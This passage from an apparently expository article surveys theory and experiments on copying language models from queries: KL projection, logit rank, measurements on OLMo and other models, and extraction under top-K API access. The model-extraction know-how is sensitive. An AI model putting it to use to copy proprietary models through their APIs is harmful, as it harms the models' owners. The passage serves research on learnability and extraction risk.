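Every mixture is at total variation distance 0.1 from W, so the copier may end up at P′ when the truth is P. The distance between P and P′ is 0.2, so the error has doubled. If the error doubled at every token, an initial error of one in a billion would exceed 1 after 30 tokens.

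### Projection in KL divergence

Liu and Moitra measure closeness by KL divergence instead. They choose Q as the point of K that minimises KL(Q ‖ W). Then, for every distribution P in K,

KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ KL(P ‖ W) − KL(Q ‖ W).

The last term is never negative, so the projection can't increase the divergence from the truth, wherever in K the truth lies. In the example with four continuations, the projection is the even mixture (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20). The divergence falls from 0.0411 to 0.0210 if the truth is P and, by symmetry, by the same amount if the truth is P′.

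The proof takes only a few lines. K is convex, so a small step from Q towards P stays inside K. Since Q minimises the divergence from W, this step can't reduce it, and its rate of change must be at least zero:

Σ (P(f) − Q(f)) · (ln(Q(f)/W(f)) + 1) ≥ 0.

P and Q both sum to 1, so the terms that come from the "+ 1" cancel. This leaves

Σ P(f) · ln(Q(f)/W(f)) ≥ Σ Q(f) · ln(Q(f)/W(f)).

The left-hand side is KL(P ‖ W) − KL(P ‖ Q) and the right-hand side is KL(Q ‖ W), which gives the inequality.

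### The optimisation solved at each token

After drawing the symbol o, the copier computes the vector

z = Σ c_h · (p(o | h) / p(o | x)) · v_ho

from the stored short vectors, using its own estimate for p(o | x). It then looks for new coefficients c′_g, one for each prefix g in the next spanner, that minimise

KL(Σ c′_g · v_g ‖ z).

Each coefficient must lie between −3r and 3r, the entries of the combination must sum to 1, and each entry must be at least a tiny positive number. This minimum is needed because negative coefficients could make some entries negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm. For the same reason, the copier uses a truncated KL divergence, which raises smaller entries to the minimum before taking logarithms. The problem is convex and has at most r unknowns, so standard methods solve it efficiently.

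In the running example, with 100 symbols and an internal tolerance of 0.01, the floor corresponds to a continuation probability of at most 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. The floor affects the divergence only through its logarithm, which grows in magnitude polynomially with the length of the string.

Suppose the copier is generating a string of four symbols in the running example and has drawn 0, then 1. Its spanner for length one is {0, 1} and its spanner for length two is {00, 11}. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the stored vectors contain all four continuations and the rows for 00 and 11 are exact. The prefix 0 has coefficients (1, 0), so z is the stored estimate of the row for 01. The table shows the effect of the projection when this estimate is rather inaccurate.

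| Distribution after 01 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True row | 0.421 | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.601 |
| Stored estimate | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.650 |
| Projection | 0.448 | 0.184 | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.631 |

The minimum is at coefficients of 0.249 for 00 and 0.751 for 11, while the correct values are 0.334 and 0.666. The divergence from the true row falls from 0.0153 to 0.0022. The projection removes the part of the estimate's error that no mixture of the two spanner rows can produce, which was most of the error.

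Liu and Moitra present this as an example of how a model can perform much better if it solves harder problems while generating, and mention OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. The comparison is loose, because the copier's extra computation only stops its own estimation errors from building up and can't make the copy better than the original.

### Why the errors now add

At each token, the copier reads a symbol and then projects. The projection can't increase the KL divergence from the true distribution. Reading a symbol drawn from the true distribution may increase it for particular symbols, but not on average, because KL divergence adds up over positions.

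Each step also adds new error, because the short vectors are only approximate and the true row may lie slightly outside K. If η is the proof's internal tolerance, the new error is at most 3√η per token, so the average divergence after T tokens is at most 3T√η. The proof separately handles strings with a prefix that the spanners don't cover. These strings have low total probability, and the floor limits how much divergence each can contribute.

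Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance by the square root of KL divergence, then turns this into a bound on the copy's error. Liu and Moitra's final bound is 10T · η⁰·¹, so a small enough η achieves any target distance. The argument doesn't use the eigenvalues that define fidelity.

### What the copier gets

The resulting program generates text without contacting the original model. It can also continue a given prefix by processing the prefix's symbols as if it had just drawn them. Multiplying the next-symbol probabilities along the way gives the copy's probability for any string. As with the other copying theorems, closeness in total variation distance guarantees little about rare prefixes. In the password model, for example, the copy described above would continue the password with random bits.

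The algorithm doesn't recover the original model's parameters. Even if the original is an HMM, the algorithm doesn't produce start, transition or emission probabilities. It doesn't produce an HMM in any other coordinates either, because the optimisation changes the state in a way that a fixed matrix generally can't reproduce. The copy may therefore have a higher rank than the original.

Liu and Moitra state that generating a string takes time polynomial in r, O, T and log(1/ε). But the optimisation they describe uses every entry in the short vectors, and the number of entries is polynomial in 1/ε. The procedure as written therefore seems to need time polynomial in 1/ε, which is still efficient in the sense used here.

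In practice, the number of queries needed for learning is the bigger obstacle. Liu and Moitra leave most of their polynomials unspecified, but some of the exponents are given. To guarantee a total variation distance of 0.1 for strings of 100 symbols, the bound of 10T · η⁰·¹ requires η = 10⁻⁴⁰. The number of continuations that the proof draws for each prefix grows with 1/η², so it is above 10⁸⁰ before any other factors. As with Kakade and colleagues' algorithm, nobody could run this one with these settings. A more careful analysis could probably lower the numbers a great deal, as suggested by the sample of 1,900 prefixes that replaced 10²³ above. Liu and Moitra's paper contains no experiments showing how many queries the method needs in practice. The main follow-up, by Golowich and colleagues, works with logits. The KL projection is no longer a convex problem for logits, so they use linear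 programming instead.

The theorem is stated for distributions of rank exactly r, but the proof only requires the tree's next-symbol distributions to be close to those of some rank-r distribution after every prefix. The algorithm therefore also copies a model that is close to low rank in this sense. The gap can be at most one over a large polynomial in r, O, T and 1/ε, for rare prefixes as well as common ones.

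## Whether transformer language models are approximately low-rank

Liu and Moitra's algorithm copies distributions that are low-rank or very close to it, so its relevance to chatbots depends on whether transformers produce such distributions. Researchers describe transformers as low-rank in at least three senses, and the theorem uses only one.

### Three matrices

The theorem uses the rank of the matrix of continuation probabilities p(f | h), or probability rank for short.

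Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study a matrix of logits instead. The rows are again prefixes, but each column combines a partial continuation f with a possible next token z. The entry is

L(z | hf) = ln p(z | hf) − the average of ln p(z′ | hf) over all tokens z′.

A model has logit rank d if this matrix has rank at most d for every choice of prefixes and partial continuations. Subtracting the average removes an additive constant that doesn't affect the softmax output. A row is enough to generate text after its prefix, because applying softmax to its entries for each f gives the next-token probabilities.

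Golowich and colleagues prove that, for strings of fixed length, this matrix has rank at most d at every prefix length exactly when a model with a state of d numbers can generate the text. Each token multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and another matrix turns the state into logits. Apart from the softmax, this model is much like Jaeger's observable operators.

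The single-token rank uses only the columns in which f is empty. A transformer's last layer computes all the logits by multiplying an internal vector of D numbers by a fixed matrix, so the single-token rank is at most D. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) gives D = 2,560 for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. This bound holds for every transformer of this design, and attackers have used it to extract the last layer of commercial models. It does not limit the other two ranks.

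### A model that copies its prefix

Suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then copies them in order, getting each bit wrong with probability 0.01. It copies the whole string correctly with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. In the probability matrix for prefixes of length 20, each row therefore has a diagonal entry of about 0.82, and its other entries sum to about 0.18. A square matrix is invertible if the diagonal entry of every row is larger than the sum of the row's other entries, so the probability rank is 2²⁰, or more than a million.

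No distribution of much lower rank comes close to this one. A matrix of probabilities whose rows sum to 1 has eigenvalues of at most 1 in absolute value, and at most r of them are nonzero if the matrix has rank r. The diagonal entries have the same sum as the eigenvalues, so they sum to at most r. Each diagonal entry is the probability of copying one of the 2²⁰ strings correctly, so a distribution of rank r copies a random 20-bit string correctly with probability at most r/2²⁰. At rank 1,000, this is below 0.1 per cent.

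The logit rank is only 20. After the prefix and j copied bits, the logit of a 1 is 2.30 if bit j + 1 of the prefix is a 1, and −2.30 if it is a 0, so each row is a linear function of 20 numbers, one for each bit of the prefix. Putting prefixes of all lengths into one matrix raises the rank to at most 21. The probability rank is so much higher because the probability of a whole continuation is a product of 20 factors that each depend on a different bit.

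The small error rate keeps the logits finite, because a model that never made mistakes would give some tokens probability zero, and zero has no finite logarithm. Golowich and colleagues show that a state of n + 1 numbers is enough to copy n bits with an error rate as small as desired. As the error rate approaches zero, the logits grow without limit while the probabilities converge, an effect of softmax that *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) also describes.

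Low probability rank doesn't guarantee low logit rank either. The two-state HMM in the running example has probability rank 2, but its logits are logarithms of ratios of sums, and taking logarithms does not generally preserve the linear relations between rows. Its exact logit rank grows with the length of the strings, although matrices of much lower rank approximate its logits well.

Transformers can repeat a passage on request, as in the copying example. If a model does this correctly more than half the time for each of N passages of the same length, its probability rank is at least N. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token passages with a vocabulary of 50,000, so N can be that large. Liu and Moitra's theorem requires the model to be close to low-rank after every prefix, including a request for repetition, so it gives no useful guarantee for a model with this ability.

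### Why the last layer does not settle the matter

Logit rank and single-token rank differ in another small model. It outputs two random 20-bit strings and then a label. The label should be 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise, but it is wrong with probability 0.01. The model has only two tokens, so their logits are always equal and opposite, and the single-token rank is 1.

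If the first string is the prefix and the second is the partial continuation, the label's logits form a table with 2²⁰ rows and 2²⁰ columns, where every entry is 2.30 or −2.30. Any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns, so the rows are orthogonal and the rank is 2²⁰. All the singular values are equal, so no matrix of much lower rank approximates the table well.

| Model | Probability rank | Logit rank | Single-token rank |
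|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of 20 bits | 2²⁰ | 20 | 1 |
| Noisy label for two 20-bit strings | 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ | 1 |
| Two-state HMM | 2 | grows with length | 1 |

Golowich and colleagues make the same point with an arbitrary table of coefficients. *ReFoRM Reading Group*, slides by Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas from a Stanford seminar in April 2026, also notes that transformers need not have low logit rank in the worst case. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained transformers have low logit rank.

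### Measuring logit rank

Golowich and colleagues first posted their measurements in October 2025. For the largest matrices, they took 200-character snippets from about 20,000 texts and cut each snippet after the first 50 to 200 characters. They kept the text before the cut as a prefix for half of the snippets, and the text after the cut as a continuation for the other half. They then combined every prefix with every continuation, using roughly 10,000 of each.

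This gives 100 million combinations, each with around 100,000 next-token logits for some models, which is too many to store. For each continuation, they kept only the 50 tokens with the highest probability after the continuation without a prefix.

The singular values of a matrix show how well matrices of lower rank can approximate it. In these experiments, the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), where the exponent α depended on the model and the text. The squared error of the best rank-r approximation, summed over all entries, is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values, which is proportional to

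Σ i^(−2α), summed over i > r.

If α is above 1/2, this sum stays bounded as the matrix grows, so a fixed rank is enough for any given relative error. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows with the matrix, and the rank must grow in proportion to the matrix's size to keep the relative error small. This matters because the full logit matrix has exponentially many rows.

For large matrices with α above 1/2, the squared error falls with the rank r as r^(1−2α). The last column of the table gives the factor by which the rank must grow to halve the squared error, according to this formula.

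| Model | Text | Exponent α | Increase in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | Wikipedia | 0.536 | 15,000 times |
| OLMo-1b | web pages | 0.539 | 7,200 times |
| OLMo-1b | Wikipedia | 0.561 | 290 times |
| Mamba-1.4b | Wikipedia | 0.563 | 250 times |
| Gemma-1b | Wikipedia | 0.565 | 210 times |
| Llama-1b | Wikipedia | 0.573 | 120 times |
| OLMo-1b | code | 0.589 | 49 times |
| OLMo-1b | mathematics | 0.590 | 47 times |
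| OLMo-1b | scientific papers | 0.598 | 34 times |
| OLMo-1b, untrained | Wikipedia | 0.374 | no fixed factor |

Training makes the singular values decay faster. If those of a matrix with 10,000 rows followed these power laws exactly, the largest 30 or so would account for half of the summed squares at OLMo-7b's exponent, compared with about 900 at the untrained model's exponent. The singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers would hardly decay. Mamba has a similar exponent despite its different architecture, so the structure isn't specific to transformers.

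Golowich and colleagues also measured the average KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions and those of the low-rank approximation. The divergence fell as a power law in the rank, at about the same rate for matrices of different sizes. Over OLMo-1b's training, it dropped sharply early on and then rose slowly.

### How low the rank would be

An exponent just above 1/2 guarantees a fixed rank, but that rank can be enormous. If OLMo-7b's power law continued in ever larger matrices, about half of the summed squares would come from singular values beyond the 10,000th. The fit leaves out the largest singular value, which may account for much of the matrix, so the error relative to the whole matrix could be smaller. But halving the remaining error would still take about 15,000 times the rank.

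Mehrotra and colleagues conclude from OLMo-1b's exponent that a matrix of constant rank approximates the logits to 99 per cent. On Wikipedia text, the same calculation gives a rank of about 10¹⁶, even if the remaining 1 per cent is squared error. The conclusion is mathematically correct, but someone copying the model could not store a basis of that size.

The measured exponents are also close enough to the threshold of 1/2 that a small trend could move them across it. Golowich and colleagues report that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrices grow. Yet they offer this as a possible reason for the lower exponents in some of their smaller matrices, which would require the exponent to rise with size. They consider the exponent stable enough to extrapolate, but the largest matrix had only 10,000 rows, and a drop of 0.04 would put OLMo-7b's exponent below 1/2.

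These results fall well short of what a learning theorem requires. The theorem that Golowich and colleagues proved in December 2025 requires the error to fall as a high power of the rank, but the average error they measured falls roughly as the 0.1 power of the rank.

### What average error hides

The prefixes and continuations in these matrices come from different texts, so a continuation rarely refers to anything in the prefix it is paired with. Such a matrix can look low-rank even if the model can recall details of a prefix very accurately.

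Suppose each of a million prefixes assigns the value 1 to a different name, and each of a million continuations queries the value of a different one of these names. If the model gives even odds for names that the prefix doesn't mention, the table of logits is zero except on the diagonal, so its rank is a million. But a table of zeros, which has rank zero, matches all but one in a million of its entries. A low-rank approximation that failed to capture the model's memory would therefore have hardly any more average error on a random sample of prefixes and continuations.

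The choice of tokens may also hide recall. The 50 tokens kept for each continuation have high probability without the prefix, so they may exclude a token that only the prefix makes likely, such as the name of a person it introduces. Golowich and colleagues repeated the measurement with 200 tokens and with 50 random tokens, and found exponents of 0.543 and 0.527, both still above 1/2. However, a random selection from a large vocabulary will usually miss that name as well.

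Keeping only 50 selected tokens also affects the KL divergence, because they restricted each distribution to those tokens before computing it. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* points out, in a related setting, that an approximation can match the relative scores within a set of tokens without matching the set's total probability.

Even a small average KL divergence per token can be too large for copying. An average of 0.01 adds up to 1 over 100 tokens. The corresponding bound on total variation distance is 0.71, so the copy could be very different from the original.

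An average error doesn't show how much the error varies between strings. Izzo compared Pythia models' next-token predictions with the next-token frequencies in their training data, using strings from that data. For 20 per cent of the strings, the total variation distance was at most 0.0056, but a long tail of other strings had large differences. Average training loss falls smoothly and doesn't reveal this variation. Izzo didn't measure the error of low-rank approximations, but it could vary between strings in a similar way.

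### Predicting one prompt from others

Another experiment by Golowich and colleagues tests continuations that follow naturally from a prefix, rather than ones paired with it at random. If the row of a target prefix is approximately a linear combination of other rows, the same combination should predict the model's continuations of the target.

The researchers used OLMo-1b, with 40,000 Wikipedia prefixes of 8 to 30 tokens and 10,000 continuations. For each of 50 target prefixes from other Wikipedia texts, they used linear regression to fit coefficients that approximate the target's logits as a combination of the other prefixes' logits. The regression required the model's logits after the target followed by each continuation. They then generated 15 tokens, five times per target. At each step, they used the coefficients to combine the model's logits after the other prefixes, each followed by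 the text generated so far, and drew the next token from the result.

The KL divergence between these predictions and the model's own, summed over the 15 tokens, averaged 2.85. Fitting the coefficients using only the logits immediately after each prefix raised the total to 10.79. The prediction for the first token was still accurate, but later ones were much worse, so single-token structure alone doesn't explain the result. For comparison, the total was 17.77 for OLMo-1b restricted to the last five tokens of text and 6.46 for an earlier checkpoint from its training.

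This is good evidence that the linear relations carry over to new text. It isn't evidence of a small basis, because each prediction could draw on 40,000 prefixes. The copy is also far from exact. A total divergence of 2.85 gives an upper bound of 1.19 on the total variation distance, which is uninformative because that distance can't exceed 1.

Some of the relations between prefixes reflect meaning. For example, the prefix whose row was closest to that of a snippet about an airstrip in Nigeria came from a text about a Canadian air base. Golowich and colleagues also found that the main linear relations between prefixes stayed largely the same when they shuffled the tokens of the continuations into nonsense, and that different trained models shared many of the relations. So the measured structure depends partly on the text itself, not just on one model or set of continuations.

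### Other regularities in logits

Later work in 2026 found other simple patterns in next-token predictions but did not test logit rank. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits after a single prefix from largest to smallest. Over the top 2,000 tokens, the logit fell almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the token's position. Sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit such a line about equally well, so sorting explains much of the pattern. Training does affect the line's steepness, which was about 0.2 in untrained models and between 1.4 and 1.7 in trained ones.

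Sorting discards the identities of the tokens, which logit rank depends on. If each row of a matrix were a different random shuffle of the same sorted curve, Narashiman and colleagues would find a perfect pattern in every row, but the matrix would generally have full rank. They describe their results as complementary to work on low rank across prompts.

Izzo tests a form of low rank, but only for single tokens. He took about 84,000 strings from Pythia's training data and recorded how often each token followed each string. He then looked for a logit matrix of rank 2,560 whose softmax came close to these frequencies. The best matrix he found matched the frequencies much better than any trained Pythia model did, including models with up to 12 billion parameters. The data therefore seem compatible with the rank limit set by the last layer, at least for these strings. However, he could fit a separate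 vector for each string, whereas a transformer has to compute its vectors from the text. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for many more strings.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the last layer also restricts training. To first order, one training step can change the single-token logits by a matrix of rank at most 2D, although the change that would reduce the loss fastest can have a rank as high as the vocabulary size. This is another reason to attribute the low rank of single-token logits to the architecture, which enforces it, rather than to language.

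### Longer prompts and harder tasks

Each prefix and continuation in the measured matrices together contained at most 350 characters, or roughly 90 tokens of English. Commercial systems accept prompts more than a thousand times as long. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's exponent was closer to the threshold than that of the 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. One pair of models doesn't establish a trend, but it gives no reason to expect larger models to have lower rank. Nobody appears to have published a direct test on a frontier model or a direct rebuttal of the original measurements.

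Long-range recall would probably raise the logit rank. Copying 20 bits requires 20 dimensions, and copying a longer passage requires proportionally more. Looking up information by name requires more still, because a prefix's row must contain an answer for every name that a continuation might include. In the example with a million names, the rank equals the number of possible names, even though each prefix mentions only one. Measuring this effect would require continuations that contain questions about their own prefixes, with results reported separately from those for unrelated prefix-continuation pairs.

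Reasoning can raise or lower the logit rank, depending on whether the model writes out its steps. The model that labels two 20-bit strings has logit rank 2²⁰ if it gives the label immediately. If it instead goes through the strings position by position and writes down whether the count so far is odd or even, each new entry depends on the previous entry and one bit from each string. When the first string is the prefix, the logits of each entry are a constant plus a multiple of one prefix bit, so the logit rank falls to at most 21.

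The probability rank is still 2²⁰, so writing out the steps wouldn't make the model low-rank in the sense that Liu and Moitra's theorem requires. If a service hides the steps and shows customers only the label, the logit rank of the text they see is 2²⁰ again.

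## Learning models of low logit rank from log-probability queries

The model that copies 20 random bits has a probability rank of more than a million but a logit rank of 20. Liu and Moitra's algorithm takes time polynomial in the probability rank. In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues published an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the logit rank, provided the learner has the logit oracle. If the logits of the model being learned are close enough to those of a model of logit rank d, the algorithm produces a program that generates text from nearly the same distribution as the model being learned, in time polynomial in d, T and O.

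### Input-switched affine networks

The state-based model that is equivalent to exact low logit rank is called an input-switched affine network. As Golowich and colleagues recount in their October 2025 paper, Foerster and co-authors proposed it in 2017 as a recurrent network that would be easy to interpret. The network keeps a state x of d numbers and repeats two operations:

draw the token y_t from softmax(B_t · x_{t−1}),

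then set x_t = A(y_t, t) · x_{t−1}.

The sampled token determines which matrix updates the state, and the softmax is the only nonlinear step. Networks of this form can also express state space layers, the main component of architectures such as Mamba.

Models of low logit rank can express noisy parity too. Golowich and colleagues note that logit rank 2 is enough, and a single number is enough if each position has its own matrices. Let x be 1 if the bits read so far at the secret positions have even parity and −1 if they have odd parity. Reading a 1 at a secret position multiplies x by −1, and any other bit leaves it unchanged. Both logits are 0 until the label, where they are 0.693x for a 0 and −0.693x for a 1. Softmax then gives the correct label probability 0.8 and the wrong label probability 0.2, as 20 per cent noise requires.

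If noisy parity is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn even these tiny networks from plain samples. The task is easy with the logit oracle, because one call after a prefix with a single 1 shows which label is more likely, without a majority vote. For 100 positions, 100 calls are enough to find the secret set and the exact noise rate, compared with 5,200 draws from the conditional sampling oracle.

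### Why the earlier algorithm does not carry over

The new algorithm still describes each prefix by bounded coefficients in a barycentric spanner, but it combines logits instead of probabilities, so two parts of Liu and Moitra's method no longer work.

Using sampled continuations to shorten the rows works when the learner combines probabilities, but it can fail when the learner combines logits. If a continuation is rare after every basis prefix, a combination of probabilities with small coefficients can't make it common, so the learner can safely miss it. A combination of logits can make such a continuation common. Suppose three tokens have logits 40, 0 and 30 after one prefix and 0, 40 and 30 after another. The third token has a probability of about 0.00005 in both cases. The average of the two rows is 20, 20 and 30, and softmax then gives the third token a probability of 0.9999.

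The earlier two-token example from Golowich and colleagues shows that rescaling a single row has a similar effect. Sampling the continuations that matter would require knowing in advance which combinations the learner will need.

The other part is the projection in KL divergence, which kept errors from doubling at every token. The divergence isn't always convex in the coefficients of the basis rows, so with many coefficients a search may stop at a poor solution. For example, if the basis has one row, which gives two tokens the logits 2 and −2, and the estimate to be projected is a fair coin, then the divergence from the softmax of the scaled row to the coin is 0, 0.603 and 0.690 for coefficients of 0, 1 and 2. A convex function with the same endpoints would be at most 0.345 at a coefficient of 1. The proof also fails, because it took a small step from one candidate distribution towards another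 and required the result to be a candidate too, but a mixture of two softmax distributions is usually not the softmax of any combination of the basis rows.

### Continuations added after failed checks

The learner starts with one test continuation for each prefix length and adds more when it finds a mistake, rather than sampling them all in advance. Each round has three steps.

1. The learner draws random prefixes from the model and finds a spanner for each length, using only the logits on the stored continuations.
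2. It draws fresh strings and computes coefficients for all their prefixes, again using only the stored continuations.
3. It checks whether the coefficients for consecutive prefixes of a string still agree when it extends both along the rest of that string. If they disagree by more than a threshold, the learner stores the continuation that exposed the error and starts a new round.

In noisy parity with three random bits and the secret set {1, 3}, suppose the spanner for length one contains only the prefix 0. The next bit has logit 0 after both 0 and 1, so any coefficient for the prefix 1 fits if the learner has stored only single bits. If the rest of the string is 00 and a label, the check compares the label's logits. A label of 1 has logit −0.693 after 000 and 0.693 after 100, so the check fails unless the learner already chose the coefficient −1. If it fails, the learner stores 00 followed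 by the label 1, and after that only −1 fits.

The stored continuation plays the same role as a counterexample in L*. With exact logits of rank d, each new continuation is linearly independent of those already stored, so at most d checks can fail for each prefix length. With approximate logits this bound can fail, because a new continuation can be nearly a linear combination of the old ones and still expose an error.

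Golowich and colleagues handle this with the elliptical potential lemma, a standard tool in the theory of sequential decisions. Low logit rank means that each continuation f has a vector ψ(f) of d numbers, and that the disagreement on f is the inner product of ψ(f) with some vector v. Let

M = λI + Σ ψ(f)ψ(f)ᵀ, summed over the stored continuations,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The determinant of M measures how thoroughly the stored continuations cover the d-dimensional space. When a check fails, v has a small inner product with every stored vector and a large one with the new vector, so the new vector must point in a direction that the others hardly cover. If the disagreement at the n-th failure is at least √n times the tolerance on stored continuations, then for a suitable λ, adding the new vector at least doubles the determinant.

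The determinant can't keep doubling for long. If no vector is longer than R, it can have grown after n failures by a factor of at most (1 + nR²/(λd))^d, so

n ≤ d · log₂(1 + nR²/(λd)).

For d = 100 and R²/λ = 10¹², this allows about 4,500 failures, or 45 per dimension. In general, the number of failures for each prefix length is at most about d times a logarithm.

### Fitting all the coefficients at once

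The learner also needs to find the coefficients. Converting them from one spanner to the next at each token could make them grow exponentially, as with probabilities. Golowich and colleagues instead solve for the coefficients of all the prefixes of a string together.

Write L(w) for the centred logit of the last token of a string w, given the tokens before it. Suppose the copier has generated a string whose token after the first s is y. Then the coefficients c_s for the first s tokens and c_{s+1} for the first s + 1 must satisfy

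Σ c_s(b) · L(b y f) = Σ c_{s+1}(b′) · L(b′ f)

for every stored continuation f, where b and b′ run over the spanner prefixes of the two lengths. There is a set of such equations for every s, and each coefficient must lie between −2 and 2. The equations and limits are all linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The copier solves a new one for each token and may revise the coefficients of earlier prefixes when it does. With spanners of 100 prefixes, the last program for a string of 100 tokens has about 10,000 unknowns.

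For most strings a solution exists, because the spanners can express the true rows with bounded coefficients and the true rows satisfy the equations. The program may find a different solution, but once all the checks have passed, the coefficients for consecutive prefixes agree to within a threshold γ, on average over strings from the model. The total error in the logits after t tokens is therefore about tγ. The bounds on the coefficients don't multiply this error, because each check measures the error of a whole combination. Summing the effects over all tokens gives a total variation distance of order T²γ.

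### Average error is enough, if it is small enough

Liu and Moitra's algorithm may query prefixes exponentially more often than the model would generate them, so their theorem requires the model to be close to low-rank after every prefix. Golowich and colleagues' learner queries only strings that join the opening of one random string, a single arbitrary token and a segment of another random string. It therefore requires only that some low-rank matrix approximate the logits well on average over these strings.

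A splice joins two unrelated texts, and, as the example with a million names showed, averages over such texts can hide a model's ability to recall its prompt. The theorem avoids this trap by demanding far smaller errors. To guarantee a total variation distance of ε*, it requires an average logit error ε such that

(T³¹ · d^9.5 · O⁴ · ε)^(1/9) ≤ ε*,

ignoring constants and logarithms. For strings of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, rank 100 and ε* = 0.1, the average error would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The theorem's bound on the number of queries, T¹³ · d⁴ · O⁴ / ε*⁴, comes to about 6 × 10⁵⁶.

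### Measurements on OLMo2-1b and TinyStories

To see how close a real model comes, Golowich and colleagues generated 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations with OLMo2-1b, each 1 to 20 tokens long, and computed the average absolute error of approximations with ranks from 5 to 500. The error barely changed when they used a matrix with a half or a quarter of the entries, which is some evidence that it would be similar for the full matrix. The error fell with the rank d roughly as d^(−0.1), a slow decline like the one in their October measurements.

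At that rate, halving the error requires 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the rank. Starting from rank 500, that is a rank of about 500,000, far beyond what a matrix with 4,000 rows can test. Cutting the error to a tenth would require ten billion times the rank.

The theorem requires the error to fall faster than d^(−9.5). If it falls as d^(−0.1), the product d^9.5 · ε in the theorem's condition grows as d^9.4, so a higher rank makes the guarantee worse. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the exponent but call their result the first end-to-end learning guarantee for a model that plausibly captures modern language models. Their notion of average error is realistic, but at the measured slope the theorem provides no guarantee for OLMo2-1b at any rank.

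A better proof might narrow the gap. Golowich and colleagues say that some polynomial dependence on T and O is unavoidable, but they don't know whether dependence on d is. It is avoidable in the special case of learning functions of n bits that are close to a weighted sum of d parities. A 1991 algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour learns these functions from queries, with a final error at most a constant times the approximation error, whatever d is. The new theorem implies a weaker version, in which the permitted approximation error shrinks as d grows.

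Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the copy wrote about a baby bear who was upset, "but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Another story introduced a family in a big house and continued, "One day was a little girl". The copy had learned the vocabulary and much of the grammar, but its stories became incoherent within a sentence or two.

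These samples show that the method can produce readable text on a real but very small transformer. They don't show how close the copy is to the original, because Golowich and colleagues don't report a distance between the two distributions. A rank of 4,000 is also not small for this model. In an input-switched affine network of that size, a single update matrix would have 16 million entries, twice the number of parameters in the original model.

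### Whether samples could replace logits

Many services return text without log-probabilities, so it matters whether the conditional sampling oracle would be enough. If no centred logit exceeds λ in absolute value, every token has probability at least e^(−2λ)/O, and the learner can estimate all the logits after a prefix to within ε from about

e^(2λ) · O · log O / ε²

draws. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4 × 10¹⁰ draws for λ = 1 and 3 × 10¹⁸ for λ = 10.

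If a service lets customers set the sampling temperature, the learner can remove the exponential factor. Sampling at temperature τ divides all the logits by τ before the softmax, so a high enough temperature brings them below 1. The learner estimates the reduced logits and multiplies them by τ. In the two-token example, at a temperature of 40, the learner could distinguish the two prefixes with 99 per cent confidence in about 800 draws.

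The question is open at ordinary temperature, and Golowich and colleagues give a reason to expect it to be hard. A model could write random bits and then a label whose logit is a weighted sum of a few parities of those bits, scaled up until the label is almost certain. The logit oracle returns the sum itself, while a sampled label shows only whether the sum is positive. An efficient learner that needed only samples, and whose error could be made exponentially small, would also learn the sign of such a sum from membership queries, which appears to be an open problem too.

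Samples can replace logits in the easier task of estimating the distance between two models, with a polynomial increase in the number of queries. Price and colleagues treat a sampled token as a very noisy reading of the next-token distribution, with a 1 for the token drawn and a 0 for every other token. Their estimator needs about (T + T²σ²)/ε² queries, where σ² is the relative variance of the readings. This variance is zero for exact logits and at most K − 1 for samples, where K is the largest number of possible next tokens. But this estimator never adds or rescales logits, so it can ignore very rare tokens, which hardly affect total variation distance.

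Some services return log-probabilities for only the K most likely tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculate how much this leaves undetermined. The copier can work out the total probability of the hidden tokens but not how it is divided among them, so two distributions that fit the same answer can be as far apart as that total. For a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on school mathematics, the hidden total averaged 0.176 when K = 20. Golowich and colleagues' linear program may need the logit of any hidden token.

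Nie and colleagues also measured how much mathematical skill a student model learned from the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on a standard test from 4.0 to 44.6 per cent. A student trained on the top-K logits for the test's prompts recovered 12 per cent of this gain. A student trained on the full logits recovered 56 per cent, though it closed 99 per cent of the gap in KL divergence. A student trained on solutions written by the fine-tuned model recovered 96 per cent.

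Text can therefore transfer a skill better than logits do, at least when the logits cover only the prompts. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, where distance is measured over complete strings generated by the model. A copy close in that sense would solve problems about as often as the original.

### Recovering the weights of an attention layer

A learner who knows the architecture can sometimes use queries to recover the weights themselves. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention head that reads a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_N, each with D entries, and returns one number. This number is the average of the values x_i · v, weighted by the softmax of the scores x_iᵀ · W · x_N. The matrix W and the vector v are unknown.

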